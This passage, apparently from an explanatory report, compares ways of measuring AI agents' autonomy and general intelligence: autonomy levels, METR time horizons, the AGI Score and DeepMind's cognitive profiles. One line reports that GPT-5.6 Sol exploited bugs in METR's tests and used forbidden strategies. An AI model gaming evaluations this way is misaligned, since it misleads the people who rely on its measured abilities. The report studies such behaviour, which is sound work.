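5. As an **observer**, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise influence the work.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it processes figures all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Someone assessing the risk of either agent would need to know both its agency and its autonomy.

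*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent along with evidence that it stays within that level, and the body would run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent were given new tools or used in a new environment. Safety obligations could then depend on the certified level, much as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

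A certificate requires a way to measure autonomy, and Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, testers repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its level.

This procedure partly measures capability. Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and an agent achieves 60% alone, 72% with approvals and 85% with advice, which puts it at Level 3. If the developer then replaces the model with one that achieves 83% alone, the agent moves to Level 5, even though the rules about when it must consult its user haven't changed. To measure the design decision, testers would also have to check what the agent does when it could finish alone but its developer has told it to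 ask first.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-level scale of progress toward AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and agents can act on a user's behalf for several days. Innovators can help with invention, and at the top level AI can do the work of an organization. OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 at the time and thought it was approaching Level 2.

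The same number means something different on each of the three scales.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | OpenAI: stage of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator | Chatbots |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | Reasoners |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | Agents |
| 4 | Expert | Approver | Innovators |
| 5 | Agent | Observer | Organizations |

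OpenAI's scale combines capability and autonomy in a single sequence. Conversation, problem solving and invention are abilities, but acting for days on someone's behalf also depends on that person's permission. Systems need not reach the levels in order. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can aid in invention while a person helps to guide it. The scale also has no level for a highly capable system that a company chooses to supervise closely.

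In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of these tasks is evidence of the system's capability, but its autonomy is limited because people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### METR's time horizon

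METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the time horizon, the best-known measure of how well agents work alone. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

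P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 2 hours and b is 1. The agent's predicted success rate is 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

Only h and b determine the curve, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent. METR (2026) says that getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

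Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the Opus 4.6 estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

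On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

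The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

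Successive doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not be equal advances. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

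A model has no clear time horizon if it cheats. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Most of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the group expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, models also had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

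Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons in real work are far shorter than METR's well-known chart suggests. Using internal data from Google and OpenAI, he puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He derived the chart-based estimates from a separate index of AI capabilities, so the comparison does not show that METR's measured horizons are wrong by that much. It is still good evidence against assuming that an agent can do a week of ordinary office work because it can do a week-long programming task.

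Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would measure how capable an agent is of working autonomously, not how much autonomy people grant it. METR has the agent work alone in every test, so the amount of supervision does not vary. In deployment, an agent could have more autonomy than a much more capable one. For example, one company could let an agent with a ten-minute horizon answer customers' emails unsupervised for months, while another could require a person to approve every action of an agent with a week-long horizon.

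To measure how much autonomy people grant agents, researchers would need records of what an agent may do without permission, how long it works between human interventions, and how often people reject its proposals. METR has described a need for similar data to estimate how much AI speeds up research. That estimate would require knowing how much time people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, and getting this information might require screen recordings or the logs of coding software. The companies that make and use agents hold most such records, so outside graders would need their cooperation to assign an autonomy level.

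## The AGI Score built on human ability tests

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a general system should be able to do. Psychologists have faced a similar question about people for more than a century, and many now use a common classification of mental abilities, with tests for each ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work.

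*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the map into a checklist for AI worth 100 points. A system's AGI Score is its total, expressed as a percentage. The 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the map.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Tests of mental ability show the same pattern. For example, people with large vocabularies are on average better at continuing a series of numbers, although the two tasks have little in common. Psychologists measure the strength of such a link with a correlation, which is 0 if scores on two tests have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together perfectly.

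Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains many correlations with a few underlying variables, called factors. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of adults and finds these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Pattern puzzles | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
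| Number series | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, but the tests fall into two pairs, which two related factors can explain and a single factor cannot. If each test correlates at 0.8 with the factor for its pair, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, then tests in the same pair should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests in different pairs at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, as in the table.

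Psychologists call the factor behind vocabulary and general knowledge crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills people acquire through learning. They call the factor behind the puzzles and number series fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in new situations. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallized knowledge remains stable for longer.

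Since the factors also correlate with each other, a further factor, called the general factor or g, can account for what they share. In the example, g would explain the correlation of 0.5 if each of the two factors correlated with it at about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Factor analysis shows that people's scores vary together in this way, but it does not establish that g is a single thing in the brain.

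Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges these factors in three layers. The top layer is g. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, visual processing and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several of the dozens of narrow abilities in the bottom layer, such as induction or memory span. The theory combines Raymond Cattell and John Horn's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence with John Carroll's large 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, by the 2000s publishers had revised almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals along CHC lines, explicitly or implicitly.

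Psychologists dispute parts of CHC theory. Horn did not accept g as a real ability, while Carroll put it at the top of the hierarchy, and researchers still disagree about how much the broad scores reveal about a person once g is known. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, but they refer readers to two critiques from 2019, one by John Wasserman and the other, *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

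The AGI Score does not use g, so the dispute over g matters little for it. The score does depend on the list of broad abilities, because each is worth a tenth of the total. If two of them are really one ability, that ability counts twice.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. They list ten abilities, give each 10 points and divide those points among narrower abilities.

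The list of ten covers thirteen of the broad abilities in CHC theory, because general knowledge combines two of them and speed combines three. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore distinguishes the independent origin of CHC theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI, weight them and certify a result. Research on people can support the theory, but it cannot show that these later decisions are right.

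A fixed list of abilities makes the grade harder to manipulate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a system cannot pass by excelling at a favorable subset, and that nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. In the matrix of Morris and colleagues, by contrast, whoever chooses the tasks can change a system's level.

Hendrycks and colleagues give every broad ability 10 points because they do not know which abilities matter most. In people, tests of fluid reasoning strongly predict performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving them extra weight, but the researchers note that this relationship may not hold for AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

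### From a puzzle to points

On-the-spot reasoning, the closest of the ten to fluid intelligence, shows how the scoring works. It has five parts.

| Narrow ability | Points available | Main test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | At least 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a logic benchmark | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | At least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
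| Planning | 1 | At least 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench's block-stacking problems | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

In one deduction question, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. He visits his teacher only by appointment, and he had none. The system should conclude that Mark went to the gym and therefore did not drive. If it gets at least 86% of such questions right, which is about the human level, it earns both points, unless further checks suggest that it memorized the answers or fails when a tester rewords the questions.

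Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with Raven's puzzles, each of which shows a grid of shapes that follows a hidden pattern, with one shape missing. They keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in pictures and in words. For each format, they average the system's percentiles relative to people on the two sets. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points, one from the 50th to just below the 90th earns 1, and one at or above the 90th earns 2.

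Suppose a system is at the 96th and 92nd percentiles on the verbal puzzles, and at the 60th and 30th on the visual ones. Its averages are 94 and 45, so it earns 2 points for the verbal format and none for the visual. It would earn one more point if its visual average rose to 50, and another at 90. GPT-5 also earned 2 of the 4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how many came from each format, but GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning elsewhere in the battery, so both may have come from the verbal puzzles.

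The remaining parts are closer to everyday life. In a theory of mind question, Mary picks up a can of moldy chips in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the test-taker has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mold. In a planning question, the test-taker has to plan a 14-day trip to three cities when only some pairs of them have direct flights. In the card sorting test, the test-taker has to infer the sorting rule from feedback alone, then abandon it when it changes without warning.

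To earn the points for theory of mind and planning, a system must reach the benchmark scores, but a grader can still withhold the points from a system that does.

Some points for other abilities are harder to earn. A system gets 2 points for visual perception if it is proficient at one of five tasks, such as captioning a photograph, and 4 points only if it is proficient at all five. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, it has to exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces. A model that scored 95% on four of these and 79% on the clock benchmark would get no points for visual reasoning.

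### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The numbers in the second column are the points available.

| Ability | Narrow abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
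| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between senses 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
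| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Phonetics 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten tasks at 1 point each, such as reading, arithmetic and reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Jolakoski and colleagues later sorted eight of GPT-5's ten scores into two categories of human intelligence, fluid and crystallized. The model earned 47% of the fluid points and 66% of the crystallized points.

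GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not perceive or generate images or process audio. The largest gain in any one ability was 7 points, for on-the-spot reasoning.

The speed score did not improve. Both models read, write and do simple arithmetic at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, which earned them 3 points. But delays count against a system, and GPT-5 is often slow to answer when it reasons at length. It was also slow with images and sound, which several of the speed tasks involve.

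Neither model earned a point for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it, as distinct from retrieving facts learned in training. In a typical test, a grader introduces the system to several fictional people, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks which person is the botanist. Other tests ask the system to remember a 3,000-word story, a limerick, a circuit diagram, or a user's wish that all emails end with a particular phrase. The system must answer in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off.

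These conditions explain the score of zero. Training sets a language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. The model can refer to anything earlier in a session, but a new session begins without that text. Developers can work around this with software that saves notes and inserts them into later sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whether a system may use such notes during the test, so a lenient grader might award a point or two for remembering a user's preferences this way.

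### Grading by hand

The AGI Score is a specification rather than a dataset. For each narrow ability, Hendrycks and colleagues describe what it covers, give a few example questions and sometimes set a threshold on an existing benchmark. Anyone can then test a system by hand and use the best evaluations available at the time.

The AGI Score uses a specification instead of a fixed dataset because a model can do well on a dataset without having the ability the dataset is supposed to test. Companies sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a benchmark, so graders should reword questions or write new ones. A specification also lasts longer than a dataset, since graders can replace a benchmark that has become too easy or too familiar.

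Relying on graders' judgment makes the AGI Score less repeatable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at their own estimates, and they let readers decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. They do not report how closely independent graders agree.

Some items leave little room for disagreement, such as the 2 points a system earns for speech recognition if it gets fewer than 5.83% of words wrong on a standard set of clear recordings. Six other points depend on the grader's taste: 2 for a synthetic voice that doesn't sound robotic, 1 for conversing without long delays or too many interruptions, and 3 for how well the system makes images and short videos. A strict grader and a lenient one could differ by all 6. The 4 points for induction are based on private puzzle sets, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the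 test exactly.

Adding up so many items by hand can also cause errors. An earlier draft by Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, one point too high, because the summary listed 5 points for working memory while the detailed results added up to 4. The published sub-scores make such errors easy to find, but they do not help with differences in judgment.

A difference of 3 or 4 points between two models would therefore mean little unless the same people had graded both. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much harder to attribute to differences in grading.

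### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength in one ability to make up for a serious weakness in another. They argue that these workarounds can make a system look more general than it is.

One contortion uses working memory in place of long-term storage. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. If the window is large enough, a user can paste in a whole codebase or months of correspondence, and the model seems to remember it. But the model has to process all this material again in each new session, which takes a lot of computation, and too much material can overload the model's attention. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the approach to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module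 that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

The other contortion is using search in place of accurate recall. Models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Developers reduce this by having the model look up documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update.

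To detect contortions, graders test narrow abilities separately and often turn tools off. They must disable search when testing for common sense or hallucinations, but can leave it on for questions about current affairs. If a model with a long context window and a search engine did a job as well as a skilled adult, Morris and colleagues would give it full credit, while Hendrycks and colleagues would still score it zero for storage.

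Each approach is useful for a different purpose. Someone choosing an AI system to answer customers' questions mainly needs to know whether it gives correct answers. It may not matter that the system looks them up, since people also rely on notebooks and search engines. Someone trying to predict where a system will fail needs to know about the workaround, because performance may drop suddenly when the notes are missing or the context window is full.

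METR's results on week-long software tasks show that workarounds have also achieved more than a zero for memory might suggest. A system may not need human-like memory to do long pieces of some kinds of work. The results do not refute the argument about accumulated context, however, because agents work faster than people and much of the record of a programming project is in its files.

### What the score leaves out

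The battery covers only cognitive abilities. It leaves out motor skills and touch, and the one task that involves movement uses a virtual mouse. It has no separate category for social skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues test through common sense, theory of mind and the recognition of facial expressions. The questions are in English, and some are specific to the United States. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the battery excludes autonomous agency, and that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

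The definition also excludes specialized economic know-how, so the score is not a forecast of which jobs AI will automate. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish intelligence from commercial value, noting that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. A system also does not need the combined expertise of all educated people. It can earn full marks for science by doing well in any two of physics, chemistry and biology.

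Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so the score also doesn't reflect improvement beyond the level needed for full marks. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, where the hardest questions are at the level of school competitions and undergraduate courses, so a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics.

Even so, few people would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a perfect score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension tested, not someone who merely has a college degree. Such a person would score at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles, solve competition algebra and multivariable calculus problems, remember a list of words two days later, and judge which of two chords is more dissonant. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people usually need tools to make the images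 and videos that an AI generates directly.

A perfect score is therefore a stricter standard than the definition suggests. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, a system could be an AGI with a score below 100%, because most well-educated adults would also score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole battery to any group of people, so it is unknown how far below 100% they would score. The thresholds came from many sources, including the average educated adult for speed, the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams for much of general knowledge, and published human results for several benchmarks. The human baseline is a composite of these, and it may be that no actual person matches it.

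### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In a September 2026 paper, Jolakoski and colleagues used GPT-5's results as their "frontier-model scores", although OpenAI had released several stronger models by then. The following estimates are therefore inferences from other tests.

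The clearest change is in adaptation, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this item to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Harvey's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026) reported that leading models scored below 1% and people scored 100% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version.

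*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two reasons to take this as evidence of better adaptation. The official leaderboard uses the same instructions for every model, without added tools, and aims to discount systems built specifically for the benchmark. Models could already solve the games when a person supplied the right strategy, so the low scores in March did not come from an inability to read the screen. Astra would probably earn the point for adaptation, but the point depends on the card sorting test, for which no result has appeared.

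There is less reason to think the long-term storage score has risen from zero. Forrester judged in September 2026 that Astra's ability to teach itself was "here for one session". The storage tests begin in a new session, so a system that learns only within a session would still fail them. Forrester's judgment is one consultancy's assessment rather than a measurement. A system that saves notes might also do better if the grader allowed them.

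Visual perception has probably improved, since the best models now get nearly all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single attempt, including those about pictures. But full marks for perception also require describing short videos and noticing when something in them is physically impossible.

If Astra matched all of GPT-5's other scores, the point for adaptation would bring it to 58%, and full marks for perception would bring it to 60%. Its true score could well be higher, because the two models differ in many ways that this calculation leaves out. The AGI Society found that Astra had not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

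Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that most of what remains is "business-as-usual research and engineering". Long-term storage, the ability to retain what was learned in earlier sessions, is the hardest constraint on reaching 95%. It is worth 10 points, and even a system that was perfect at everything else would need at least 5 of them.

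## Comparing AI with a representative sample of adults

No group of people took the full set of tests behind the AGI Score. Under Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, people and AI systems would take the same tests. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg and Morris, released the framework in March 2026. They argued that earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, lacked robust comparisons with people and did not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

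### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several faculties to work together. The last column of the table lists the closest items in the AGI Score.

| Faculty | What it covers | Closest items in the AGI Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
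| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions | Writing, voice |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | No separate category |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills | Long-term memory storage, adaptation |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time, including facts about the world | General knowledge, long-term memory |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, arithmetic |
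| Metacognition | Knowing one's own abilities and monitoring one's own thinking | No separate category |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habitual responses, switching between tasks | Planning, adaptation, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions to problems in particular domains | Mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Theory of mind |

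Attention, metacognition and executive functions are the main additions to Hendrycks and colleagues' list, which is based on CHC theory. Metacognition includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors and remembering where information came from. The AGI Score covers parts of metacognition, for example by giving points for avoiding hallucinations.

Knowledge, literacy and mathematics, the areas in which GPT-5 earned nearly full marks, are not separate faculties on DeepMind's list. The list puts world knowledge under memory, reading under perception and writing under generation, and it splits mathematics between reasoning and problem solving. A DeepMind profile would therefore spread GPT-5's strengths over five faculties and mix them with abilities at which the model was weaker.

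Speed counts toward the AGI Score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, on tasks from every faculty. They consider speed only partly cognitive because it also depends on hardware and network connections, but it still affects how useful a system is. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly, and a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

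The faculties overlap, so one weakness could lower a system's results in two or three of them. Burnell and colleagues put working memory under executive functions because it depends on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They list the ability to ignore distractions under attention, but note that researchers often treat it as an executive function. They call their list of faculties a starting point and expect future AI systems to have abilities that do not fit it.

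A high score in social cognition can be a concern because the category includes deception and persuasion, which Burnell and colleagues say could count as harmful capabilities in some contexts. The profile would show how well a system can deceive people, but not how often it tries to. The researchers call such tendencies "propensities" and leave them to separate tests.

### The three-stage protocol

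In the first stage, testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should be held out, meaning developers have not seen them and so cannot have trained the system on the answers. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a format such as multiple choice can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

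In the second stage, a large sample of people do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, examples, tools and answer format. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues want to capture a wide range of human ability, but they restrict the sample this way because many real situations require knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education. They do not specify which countries the sample should represent, which would matter for questions about history, law or social norms.

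In the third stage, testers score every person and AI system on each of the ten faculties, then find the percentage of people the system outperforms on each. These percentiles form the system's cognitive profile. The simplest way to get a faculty score is to combine the results of its tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might be more informative. This statistical method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

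Testers should also report how uncertain each result is. A badly worded prompt can lower a score, a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to test, and an AI system may give different answers to the same question.

### Three kinds of profile

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems and discuss three kinds of profile:

- **Below the median in at least one faculty.** The system has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
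- **Above the median in all ten.** The system will probably perform well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile in all ten.** The system can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of faculties.

One option is to require a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Even the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, since a practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

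Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is harder than scoring above it in any one. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that does so as matching at least 50% of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the people it beats at reasoning may not be the same people it beats at social cognition. If the ten abilities were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to rise together, so the real share would be larger. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 1 in 11. An AI system with this profile would be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

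Sampling error also makes this result hard to establish. Suppose a system would outperform 52% of all eligible adults in every faculty, and testers recruit 400 of them. The standard error of each percentile is about 2.5 points, so the system has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring below the sample median in any given faculty. If these errors were independent, it would score above the median in all ten faculties only about 9% of the time. If the same people took every test, the errors would be partly correlated and that figure would be higher, but a system close to the median could still easily get the wrong profile.

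Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten percentiles into a total, and they do not explicitly say why. One possible reason, based on their argument about weaknesses, is that a high total could hide a faculty in which the system does worse than most people. They also say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty affects performance in real life. Without that evidence, any choice of weights would be hard to justify.

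The framework doesn't set a percentile at which a system becomes an AGI. According to the framework, though, a system that lags behind people in any faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". A profile that shows such a lag could therefore be strong evidence against a claim of AGI, but with a good profile, people could still disagree about how high the percentiles have to be.

### How the choice of people changes the result

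DeepMind's two frameworks use different human baselines: skilled adults for the 2023 levels, and a broad sample for the 2026 protocol.

Suppose testers ask 1,000 adults to draw up a work schedule for a hospital ward, and score each schedule from 0 to 100. Of these adults, 100 prepare schedules for a living. An AI system scores 60 on the same task.

| Comparison group | People | People who score below 60 | System's percentile |
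|---|---|---|---|
| Professional schedulers | 100 | 30 | 30th |
| Other adults | 900 | 810 | 90th |
| Whole sample | 1,000 | 840 | 84th |

On this task, the system scores at the 84th percentile of the broad sample but at the 30th percentile of skilled adults, below the 50th percentile required for the Competent level. The first figure is useful for judging whether the system plans better than most people, and the second for a hospital that is thinking of replacing its scheduler.

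A broad sample makes it easier to compare faculties, because all ten percentiles refer to the same population. If testers used adults skilled in each task instead, the 60th percentiles in translation and programming would refer to different groups, one of which might be much harder to beat.

A broad sample sets a low standard for specialized knowledge. Burnell and colleagues classify medical, legal and financial knowledge as part of memory. Most adults know little medicine, so a model could reach a high percentile on medical questions without knowing as much as a doctor. The choice between a broad sample and a skilled group matters much less for abilities that nearly all adults have, such as understanding speech, because the two groups are then almost the same people.

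### Testing a model or a whole system

Developers usually deploy a model (the trained network) as part of a larger system. The surrounding software, often called a harness, gives the model instructions and may let it search the internet, run code or call other models. Testers have to decide whether to grade the model alone or the whole system.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. Results for the model alone would also poorly predict what people can do with the deployed product.

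They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The harness can also change what a task measures. For example, questions about historical events no longer test a system's memory if it can look up the answers online. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as one of several "capability contortions".

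They recommend deciding such cases test by test and, at a minimum, giving the human participants the same tools. Equal access makes the comparison fairer, but the history questions still would not test memory, because the people would be searching too. To measure memory, testers would have to turn off search for everyone, but then they would not be testing the system as people use it. A profile might need two results for some abilities, one with tools and one without.

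In practice, DeepMind researchers have not always tested whole systems. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues including Burnell, uses only questions that a model answers in a single turn, so that the results would reflect the model rather than its tools or harness. This is reasonable for finding out whether models make elementary mistakes, but the results may not apply to a product that checks its answers with other software.

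Differences in setup have already caused disputes. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) describes one at Kaggle, the Google-owned data science competition platform where Kang and Aaron work. After Kaggle published a benchmark with one AI company, a competitor objected to the results, reran the benchmark, and reported a much better score for its own model. The competitor had used compaction, which condenses earlier text so that a long task fits within the model's context window. Kaggle had not enabled compaction for any model. The two scores therefore came from different systems, even though the model and benchmark names were the same. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 also came from a difference in setup.

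### The Kaggle competition

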